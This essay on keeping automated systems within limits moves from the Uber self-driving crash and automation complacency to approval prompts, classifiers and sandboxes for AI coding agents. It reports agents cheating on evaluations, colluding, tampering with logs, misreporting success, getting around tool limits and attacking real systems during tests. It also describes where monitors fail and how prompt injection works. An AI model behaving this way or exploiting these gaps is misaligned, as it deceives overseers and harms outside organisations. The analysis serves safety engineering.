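| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object and assumes she is stationary |
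| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | She becomes an unknown object again, partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | She becomes a bicycle again, now fully in the car's path, and it is too late to steer around her |
| 0.2 | The software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
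| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit her.

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It also made no allowance for people who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did nothing for the next second. Uber had programmed this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the software planned a gentle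 slowdown instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. This was a separate checker of the kind described earlier, but Uber's installation switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system switched on and perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo which system would have priority, so both could run together.

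The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it.

The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators. Uber had put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, then cut this to one, which let it run more cars. A camera recorded each operator, but supervisors rarely checked the video. They had still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in the year before the crash, so the company had reason to expect the problem.

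### Automation complacency

Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully than it needs, usually because it rarely fails. Researchers have found it in air traffic control and in simulated industrial plants, and investigators found it in the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so a supervisor can become less effective as the system becomes more reliable. The Tempe operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. The operator was watching television at the wheel, which broke a rule that Uber taught in training, but the NTSB treats such prolonged distraction as a typical effect of complacency.

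Even an attentive supervisor needs time to notice a hazard, understand it and act. At 44 miles per hour, a car covers about 20 metres each second during that time, and the Volvo then needed roughly another 21 metres to stop. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond. When the operator looked up, with one second left, the car was about 18 metres from the woman and would have hit her even if the operator had braked fully at that instant.

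In the RSS formula for a safe distance, response time is a known value, such as half a second. Nobody can give a reliable upper limit on the response time of a supervisor who may be looking at a phone.

### Remote staff who answer questions

Companies that operate driverless robotaxis employ remote staff. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what such staff do. His office published a set of replies that opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026).

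In its reply, Waymo wrote that its remote staff do not watch the cars. A car sends them a question when it meets something ambiguous, and a person might then suggest a path around an obstacle. The car keeps control while it waits, usually works out what to do before anyone answers, and can reject the advice. Aurora's driverless trucks also get only advice from remote staff, and a truck that gets no answer is supposed to pull over safely.

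Other companies allow more direct control. Tesla's staff can drive a car themselves as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. According to Stanford CIS, Baidu's remote drivers in China steer, brake and accelerate with controls like those in a car.

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). About half of the assistants work in the Philippines, while a specialist team in the United States handles collisions and other complex events.

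Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies would disclose how often its remote staff step in. The California figures given earlier allow a partial estimate. At 357,000 rides a week, four interventions per 100 rides works out to about 2,000 interventions a day in that state, counting only help for stopped cars.

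Waymo argues that the number of requests is not very informative, because its cars resolve most of them without help. It would be more useful to know how often advice changes what a car does, and how often that advice is wrong. Markey asked for the share of requests that changed a car's plan, but Waymo treated this as confidential too.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, also gives Waymo's typical one-way communication delay as 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from the Philippines. A car at 25 metres per second travels about 6 metres in 250 milliseconds. That delay would matter a great deal to someone steering the car remotely, but it matters much less for advice to a car that does its own braking.

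All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But the report cites an NTSB investigation into a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after a remote assistant gave the car wrong information. A car can reject bad advice only if it can tell that the advice is bad, and it asks for help mainly when it is unsure.

Under this arrangement, nobody has to stay alert for hours in case something goes wrong, which was the worst part of the Tempe operator's job. But the car has to detect early enough that it needs help. Uber's software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for a remote assistant to do anything.

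Requests can also arrive all at once, as they did during San Francisco's power cut. When hail hit Beijing in September 2025, robotaxis run by Pony.ai pulled over by themselves. Yu Fei, a remote assistant, then spent several hours checking the stopped cars and calling their passengers, according to KrASIA's *China’s robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*.

### Approving everything

Humans usually supervise AI agents through approval prompts. Before the agent runs a command or changes a file, the software pauses and asks the user to allow or refuse the action. Like a remote assistant, the user only has to answer questions. But most of the questions concern harmless actions, so the user can become complacent, much as the Tempe operator did.

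Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93% of prompts, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because most commands are safe. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

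Anthropic gave the same commands to its automatic checker, which blocked 937, or 89%. People caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the share blocked to just under 90%. The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects, and commands chosen to be clearly dangerous may also be easier for software to recognise. These limitations less easily explain why attention fell over a session, which matches the research on complacency.

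### A classifier in place of the user

The checker is part of Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for most individual and team users in August 2026. The agent can read files and edit the current project without further checks. Most other actions go to a classifier, a language model instructed to block actions that are dangerous or go beyond what the user authorised.

The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, it examines the action again with more reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, the quick stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. The second stage also let more harmful actions through. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which Claude tried to do something dangerous that the user had not authorised. The quick stage alone missed 6.6% of these, and both stages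 together missed 17%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might sway its decision, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain a prompt injection. But if an agent cancels a job by number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the number in a search or made it up.

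When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software hands the decision to the user.

Outside testers have found further weaknesses. The safety company Apollo Research tried to get artificial examples of harmful behaviour past the classifier. The share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In a separate test on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*.

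Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That is sensible as long as such reviews are rare enough for people to read each change properly.

### Two hundred requests a day

Suppose a reviewer gets 200 requests a day, one of which is harmful. A reviewer who approves everything makes the right decision 99.5% of the time but stops no harm. Their record looks almost the same as a careful reviewer's until something goes wrong.

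Suppose a careful reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses only 2% of harmless ones. The reviewer would still make about four mistaken refusals a day and fewer than one correct one. Because over four fifths of the refusals would only delay legitimate work, the reviewer would feel pressure to refuse less often.

Over 250 working days, there would be 250 harmful requests. The table applies Anthropic's figures to them:

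| Arrangement | Requests a person reads each day | Harmful requests that get through |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 250 |
| A person catches 13.6% | 200 | 216 |
| A person catches 17% of harmful requests among the first 50 each day and 5% among the rest | 200 | 230 |
| A classifier misses 17% and wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless requests, and a person correctly judges whatever it flags | About 1.6 | About 43 |

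The comparison is rough because the rates come from different tests, and the last row generously assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes. But that reviewer has a much easier job. About half of the flagged requests are harmful, compared with one in 200 before, so the reviewer has good reason to read each one. However, the reviewer never sees the 43 harmful requests that the classifier missed.

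### Setting limits and reviewing exceptions

Reviewing every step would be slow even if people never lost concentration. An agent that takes two seconds per action can finish 200 actions in under seven minutes. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action adds an hour and 40 minutes.

Manheim draws on a 2018 report on military technology by Richard Danzig to argue that approving every decision would give up the speed of AI. People who slow AI down to human speed, Manheim argues, might as well use simple automation that offers a person predefined choices, while people who let it run at full speed can't really control it. Danzig compares people in the second position to riders crossing hidden ground on powerful animals that they have little ability to assess.

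The argument is strongest for systems that must react at once, such as a car in traffic, and weaker for coding agents. If an agent writes in an hour what would take a programmer a week, a full day of review still saves time. An agent that saves no time may still be able to do work that its user can't.

Manheim proposes that people set the limits and review only the exceptions, as in the dynamic safety envelope. Waymo's remote assistance and Anthropic's auto mode partly follow this pattern. People also seem to review more actively when the question is worth their attention. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users refuse only 3% of requests for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Some of those rejections are probably about taste rather than safety. Still, a plan describes the whole task in terms the user can judge, while a single command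 may mean little to someone who hasn't followed the previous 50.

### From the driver's seat to the code

People can also make mistakes when they write the software and set its limits. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, an automation researcher who advised the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, argues that self-driving cars move human error from drivers to programmers, at the start of the chain of events that leads to a crash. Cummings points out that NHTSA described the driver's error as only the last event in that chain, not necessarily the cause. This weakens the suggestion that removing the driver would remove most of the danger, which advocates of self-driving cars often support by saying that human drivers cause 94% of crashes.

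Cummings gives the example of a Cruise robotaxi that began a left turn in June 2022 and then stopped in the middle of the junction. Its software had predicted that an oncoming car would turn, although the car was going too fast to turn. The car went straight on and hit the robotaxi. Such errors are hard to deal with because they stay hidden until a particular situation triggers them.

The argument doesn't show that programmers' errors cause as many crashes as drivers' errors did. A company can also correct a fault in every car at once, while nobody can do the same for a bad habit shared by thousands of drivers. But every car has the fault until somebody finds it. The Tempe crash involved both kinds of error. The operator was looking at her phone, and months or years earlier someone at Uber had decided that the software should wait a second before braking.

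Users of agents can make the early mistake themselves. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Auto mode suspends these broad rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

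## Can limits hold for an agent that can reason about them?

A self-driving car that must stay 40 metres behind a lorry does not search for a way around the rule. Its controller may drive badly, but its task does not reward it for finding situations the monitor misses. An AI agent can often learn a good deal about its limits from the error messages it receives when a checker refuses a command, and it may be able to open the file that contains the rules. Its training has also rewarded it for finishing tasks. In proposing dynamic safety envelopes in 2018, Manheim conceded that a system aware of its constraints can design plans that avoid them, and that the method would therefore not scale to AI as intelligent as people.

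A small gap in a checker matters much more when the controller searches for it. Suppose a checker stops 999 of every 1,000 kinds of harmful action. A controller that makes mistakes at random gets past the checker about once in 1,000 mistakes. A controller that tries one kind after another will find the gap after about 500 attempts on average, or 17 minutes at two seconds per attempt, and can then use it every time.

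Some limits hold even against a hostile controller, though. Simplex doesn't need a well-behaved main controller. The simulated highway tests described earlier included a controller that had learned to crash, yet only one of 800 runs with rules ended in a crash. But that controller had five possible actions, and the laws of motion determined what each would do. It had presumably also been trained without the rules, so it had no practice at evading them.

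Manheim also argued, in a later online debate about guarantees for advanced AI, that engineers need complete models of the domain and of how the system can fail to build a failsafe like RSS. The other side proposed restricting what each system can reach. A surgical robot with no network connection, for example, can kill at most the patient on the table. Manheim accepted that people can build checks for individual tasks, but argued that nobody can define in advance the permitted outputs of a system meant to do anything.

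### Instructions from strangers

An attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent work against its limits, even if nothing in its training or task would lead it to. Driving has no close equivalent. A car's software recognises a limited set of road signs and uses each in a particular way. It receives the passenger's destination separately, so no billboard can change the destination. A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page all as text. It learns in training to give a stranger's text less authority than the user's, but attackers can look for wording that overcomes this tendency.

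Attackers can also target many agents at once. Someone who wants to interfere with a robotaxi usually has to be near it, whereas text planted on a popular page reaches every agent that opens it.

The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people attack AI models with prompt injections and with jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its own restrictions). According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, attackers in the November 2026 contest succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant of 24 models and in 11.4% against the least resistant. If attempts on a model were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 230 attempts on the most resistant model and six on the least resistant. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures, and some targets may be much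 harder than others, but 230 is still a small number for a program that can send attempts automatically.

RSS assumes that other drivers will stay within reasonably foreseeable limits. Most drivers do, because they don't want a crash either, but someone attacking an AI agent will choose text that falls outside the defender's assumptions.

### What agents did in 2026

In several incidents in 2026, agents went past their limits without any attacker involved. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have internet access. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that this was because of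 a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

A model that believes its target is simulated has some excuse for attacking it. Anthropic tested this explanation by adding stronger signs to one transcript that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 attacked anyway, although it recognised that real harm had become more likely. However, none of the models pursued anything beyond the assigned exercise or concealed evidence of what it had done, and some tried to stop. The tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on released models, and the company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

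The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar problem in its own tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, as it normally did at the time, so the model had to stay within the exercise's intended limits by itself.

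Some unintended actions occurred outside hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) groups them into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required an access token or a fee, and got around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the earlier break-ins. The fetch-tool cases are still direct evidence for Manheim's concern, because a runtime limit was in place and the agent found another way to continue.

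In the largest incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The independent evaluator METR investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents developed a cheat that worked across a whole cybersecurity evaluation. They then spent days working together on ways to make the scoring system accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

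About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, although each was in a separate sandbox. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and declined to take part. The three investigators spent six days in total at OpenAI, so they may have missed a lot.

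In October, agents in an outside company's evaluation probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* says the agents accessed no private data.

#### Rates in ordinary work

Incidents like these attract attention partly because they are unusual. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) measured how often coding agents misbehaved in 8,600 real sessions. About 2% of sessions contained severe evasion of monitoring, and about 2% contained severe misreporting of success. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. One reported that it had converted a set of tests but had deleted one it failed to convert. At these rates, a company with 1,000 sessions a day would have about 20 severe cases of each kind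 daily.

Gray Swan also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating here includes fooling the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free space in storage shared by several teams, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. This is much the same mistake as deleting "old_results". The table combines the tracker's figures with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

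| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The differences suggest that developers can greatly reduce cheating, and an agent that rarely looks for loopholes tests its limits much less often. But even the best model cheats too often to run without a limit where one failure would be serious, and operators do not always choose that model.

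Agents' own reports are not a reliable check either. In July, the UK institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

#### Cheating that spreads between agents

The agents in OpenAI's incident shared what they found. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this kind of sharing in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

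Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from cheating. Most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. The effect persisted on a new problem with no earlier submissions to read, where 70% of the agents that had once seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

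Even when a runtime checker correctly blocks an action, other agents may read about the attempt in a shared log and try the same approach. By contrast, when a monitor rejects one self-driving car's lane change, nearby cars don't become more likely to attempt it. Operators could presumably reduce the problem by keeping rejected attempts out of the records that agents read, but programmers often want them included so that agents don't repeat honest mistakes.

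### Who can write the specification?

If agents exploit gaps in their limits, one response is to specify their behaviour much more thoroughly. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued on Twitter in 2021 that people worried about extinction from AI were making a serious mistake by rejecting the safety practices of other engineering fields. In 2022 Achiam called for a detailed specification, perhaps hundreds of pages long, of specific behaviours and error tolerances for each area of use.

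In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes quotes both remarks and disagrees. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly anything a capable person can. Byrnes studies AGI safety and previously worked as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor package for a probe that entered the Sun's outer atmosphere.

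Those engineers first established what a device had to do and in which conditions. A sensor might have to report one quantity every few milliseconds, with no more than a stated amount of noise, within a stated temperature range. They then built models that predicted the device's performance from the properties of its parts. When they tested the device, they took many measurements and compared them with the predictions, because a device that passes a test for unexpected reasons may still have an undiscovered fault.

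Byrnes asks how this would work for an AI system that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody, including Bezos, could have specified how to run a modern cloud-computing business, because the idea did not exist yet. Such an AI system would be valuable largely because it would do things nobody had thought of, so its owner could not list the right action for every situation. The system would also make decisions too quickly for people to judge each one.

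A natural defence of Achiam's position is that the specification need only list what the AI system must not do. As one commenter pointed out, the law already does much of this for human founders. Byrnes replies that a capable system will find loopholes if it obeys only the letter of the list, however long the list is. If it obeys the spirit, the list could consist of a single item, "Don't do bad things", and the other 300 pages would add nothing. Nobody knows how to make a system reliably obey the spirit of either list.

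I don't think the second half of this dilemma fully holds, because a long list can tell a well-intentioned agent things it couldn't otherwise find out, such as which of two similar databases holds live customer data. Another commenter noted that AI companies already write very large specifications for their models, and that these grow as the models become more capable. Byrnes's argument works better against the idea that a longer list could make up for an unreliable agent.

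Byrnes argues that without the engineers' methods, nobody has a chance of making such a system work the first time, and a powerful enough AI system might not allow a second attempt. The specification would presumably have to describe the AI system's motives or disposition rather than its individual actions. Byrnes doesn't know how to write such a specification and thinks no company is close to doing so.

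### Testing a longer list of prohibitions

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gives some evidence about loopholes. It tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, each with three versions of the prompt. The first version didn't mention cheating. The second told the model to solve the task legitimately. The third listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure.

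The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and the instructions made four models cheat more. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching for published solutions toward probing the systems that ran the test. Byrnes would predict this shift from a list of prohibitions, but the list still cut cheating by about three quarters.

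These prohibitions were only text in a prompt. A separate program could have enforced them more strictly, but only as written, and how much a written rule misses depends on the kind of rule. A list of forbidden websites misses every site its writer didn't think of, whereas a sandbox with no network connection blocks all of them without a list.

### Narrow tasks and unwanted outcomes

Some of Byrnes's commenters thought the example of an AI Bezos set the standard too high. One suggested working towards 99.99% reliability on much narrower tasks, which would help just as reliable brakes help without solving every traffic problem. Byrnes compared this to engineering a car for a dry, warm, indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour. The car might work 99.99% of the time there and almost never at high speed in cold rain. Language models can likewise be reliable in familiar situations without being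 robust in strange ones, and people keep finding new jailbreaks.

The car industry's answer is the operational design domain, which would keep that car on its track. Byrnes objects mainly that companies will want AI systems that can operate outside such limits, because a system that can run a whole business is worth far more than one that can do a few approved jobs. Another commenter was more hopeful about restricted systems. An AI system that writes mathematical proofs, for example, can be extremely capable while affecting little outside its computer, and a program can check the proofs.

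A commenter who had worked on large cloud systems said that each improvement in reliability beyond about 99.9% costs far more money than the one before and sacrifices far more features and development speed. An agent that takes 200 actions a day and gets 99.9% of them right makes a mistake about every five days. At 99.99%, it makes one about every 50 days, which may still be too often if the mistake could be deleting a database.

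Another suggestion was to build a reliable system from many unreliable agents that check one another. If three reviewers each miss 10% of harmful actions and their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss only 0.1%, but if they share a blind spot, all three can miss 10%. Vaid's experiments and the Hugging Face incident suggest that agents can go wrong together, especially when they read one another's work, so operators should not assume the lower figure.

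Another commenter drew on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whose method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), applies ideas from control theory to accidents. On this view, engineers need to specify only the outcomes they must prevent and the states in which something outside the system's control could produce those outcomes, rather than everything the system does. For example, if lightning must not hit a piece of equipment, engineers can treat being outdoors in a thunderstorm as a state to prevent, without predicting where the lightning will strike.

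In the PocketOS case, the unwanted outcome is the permanent loss of customers' data. The dangerous state is an agent running where it can read a token that can delete live data along with its backups. An engineer could have forbidden that state without guessing that a credential mismatch in the test environment would lead the agent to delete a volume. This partly answers Byrnes, because the rule restricts the agent's circumstances and doesn't rely on the agent to interpret it.

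### A hazard analysis of a coding agent

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) tries STPA and two related methods on a coding agent inside a generic leading AI company, reconstructed from public documents. The company monitors its agents, runs at least some of them in sandboxes, and normally has people review code before it enters the main codebase. The paper defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably restrict, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

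STPA proceeds from an unacceptable outcome back to its possible causes. The table follows one of their examples:

| Step | Example from the analysis |
|---|---|
| Loss: an outcome the company cannot accept | People lose control of the company's infrastructure or code |
| Hazard: a state that can lead to the loss | The safeguards do not match the model's real capabilities or autonomy |
| Constraint: what the system must do about the hazard | Detect the mismatch, then strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model |
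| Unsafe control action: a command that fails to prevent the loss | The safety team stops an agent after it has already produced harmful output |
| Loss scenario: how that could happen | The approval procedure takes too long, or the warning reaches the team late |

In this example, the monitor detects the problem and the stop command works, but the command comes too late, much as Uber's car detected an emergency and then waited a second. Carlucci and colleagues question, among other details, a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. An agent that takes an action every two seconds would take 900 actions in that time. Some companies also describe monitoring that examines a session only after it ends, when the new code may already be in use.

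Their second method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, looks for gaps in a plan for how an organisation will control something. They applied it to published safety policies and relevant laws and found about 50 points that were incomplete or inconsistent. For example, the documents specify who can widen an agent's deployment but not who can narrow it. The documents also describe sandboxes and lists of permitted commands without specifying who keeps the underlying rules up to date. The companies may have people in these roles and not mention them in public.

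The third, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, examines how a well-designed system can deteriorate through normal work. Staff grant exceptions one at a time, remove alerts that never find anything, and leave the review rules unchanged while the codebase grows. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they weaken several safeguards. A new model can also suddenly make a monitor's settings out of date.

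Two of their patterns involve the agent's own output. As an agent contributes more code, tests and documentation, people and software come to judge its new work partly against its earlier work. If the agent has a consistent bias, the tests may come to share it. Reviewers also tend to read the agent's explanation along with its code, and then check whether the code does what the explanation says instead of judging the code independently. Anthropic's auto mode avoids a version of this problem by withholding the agent's explanations from its classifier.

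The analysis is useful because tests of the model alone would not reveal a slow approval procedure or an overworked reviewer. But it only lists possible problems, without showing that they occur. Carlucci and colleagues don't rank the problems because they lack data on how often each happens, and they acknowledge that other analysts might list different ones.

It also only partly answers the objection about agents that look for loopholes. The Functional Resonance method assumes that people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades a monitor. STPA can include such an agent, but somebody still has to find the states from which it could cause harm, and the agent, unlike lightning, may search for states the engineers missed. A constraint that safeguards must match a model's real capabilities is also hard to enforce, since nobody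 can measure all those capabilities. Manheim's requirement for a complete model of failures is less demanding when engineers start from a few unacceptable outcomes, but it still applies.

### Limits that don't need the agent's cooperation

Some constraints hold up better than others against an agent that reasons about them. The best ones would work even if the agent tried hard to defeat them, and don't require anyone to predict its plan:

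| Limit | What it relies on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | The agent's cooperation | Almost none |
| Review based on the agent's explanation | The agent's honesty | The reviewer's time |
| List of forbidden commands | A prediction of every harmful route | Some mistaken refusals |
| Risk learned from past runs | The agent behaving as it did before | Data and false alarms |
| Sandbox with no network connection | A correct configuration | No live websites or services |
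| Spending cap at the payment provider | The provider's own security | Some legitimate payments have to wait |
| Backup that the agent has no means of altering | Separate credentials | Storage, and work lost since the last copy |
| Switch that cuts the power | A person who uses it in time | Everything on those machines stops |

The network, spending, backup and power limits don't depend on what the agent intends, and neither does least privilege in general. They also hold against prompt injection, because an attacker who takes over the agent gains only the access the agent already has.

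Limits still have to be built correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search of recent internal evaluations of unreleased models for sandbox escapes. In evaluations that used Anthropic's own sandbox software, the company found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach something outside. It did find models using configuration mistakes, although none of these led to a compromise of outside systems. This is fairly good evidence that well-built sandboxes hold, but it comes only from the company that built them, and OpenAI's separate sandboxes did not keep its agents from communicating. A mistake in a car's geofence can go unnoticed for years if no route crosses it, whereas an agent stuck on a task may test every part of its sandbox.

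Anthropic has therefore added a second layer, a classifier that checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It may miss a new kind of attempt, but an agent would have to get past both the classifier and the sandbox.

Hard limits can disrupt useful work. After the October cases, Anthropic cut live web access in all its internal tests (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). That protects outside websites from those tests but makes it harder to learn how a model behaves on the real web, where customers will use it. The company had already paused some training and moved teams to security work, and those teams had to meet set security criteria before returning to their earlier jobs (Axios, 2026,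 *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

One of Byrnes's commenters proposed limiting physical resources, such as computing power and electricity, and adding a switch that could cut the power to a data centre. Such a switch is simple enough to make reliable with ordinary engineering, even if nobody understands the AI system it controls. But it works only if somebody recognises the danger early enough, a weakness that STPA also revealed in the stop command.

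Isolating an agent cannot prevent harm caused by the output it is allowed to produce. A coding agent in a sandbox with no network connection can still write a program with a hidden flaw that takes effect when someone installs the program elsewhere. To prevent this, a person or another system has to review the code itself rather than rely on the agent's description of it. The sandbox allows that review to wait until the agent has finished, but a company that wants to use the code within minutes loses much of that advantage.

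## Showing that a constrained system is safe enough

Even when an agent's limits hold, someone has to decide whether the agent and its limits together are safe enough to use. The most obvious evidence is a long record without accidents. Self-driving companies measure such records in miles, and Mobileye's researchers proposed RSS partly because they thought nobody could drive enough miles to prove a car safe.

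### The argument against proof by mileage

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the chance of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving. They assume society will accept machine drivers only if they are 1,000 times safer, with one fatal accident in a billion hours. They compare this rate to the chance of an aircraft's wing coming off in mid-air. A billion hours of driving is roughly thirty billion miles.

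Even a clean record over that distance would not settle the matter. Suppose a system has an accident with probability p in each trial, and testers run 1/p independent trials. The probability that they observe no accident is:

(1 − p)^(1/p)

If a car has probability p of a fatal accident in each hour of driving, the 2017 paper proves that its chance of driving 1/p hours without one is at least e⁻², or about 14%, whenever p is below 0.1. This bound is loose, and for small p the true chance is close to e⁻¹, or 37%. A car that averages one fatal accident every hundred million hours, ten times as often as the target allows, could therefore quite easily drive that long without one and have the same record as a car that never crashes.

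The same arithmetic applies to an agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks:

| Runs | Chance that all of them are clean |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 20,000 | 14% |
| 30,000 | 5% |
| 50,000 | 0.7% |

A developer needs about 30,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that an agent fails no more than once in 10,000 tasks. (The rule of thumb is three divided by the maximum acceptable failure rate.) If one run fails, the number needed rises to about 47,000. The runs must also be independent and resemble real work. If all 30,000 are variations on the same 50 refunds, the effective number of independent runs is much closer to 50.

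Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that every software change, even of one line, creates a new system that needs its own test miles. They don't think simulation avoids this. A simulator may match reality for one version of the driving software but not for the next, which might behave oddly and confuse human drivers in a way nobody modelled.

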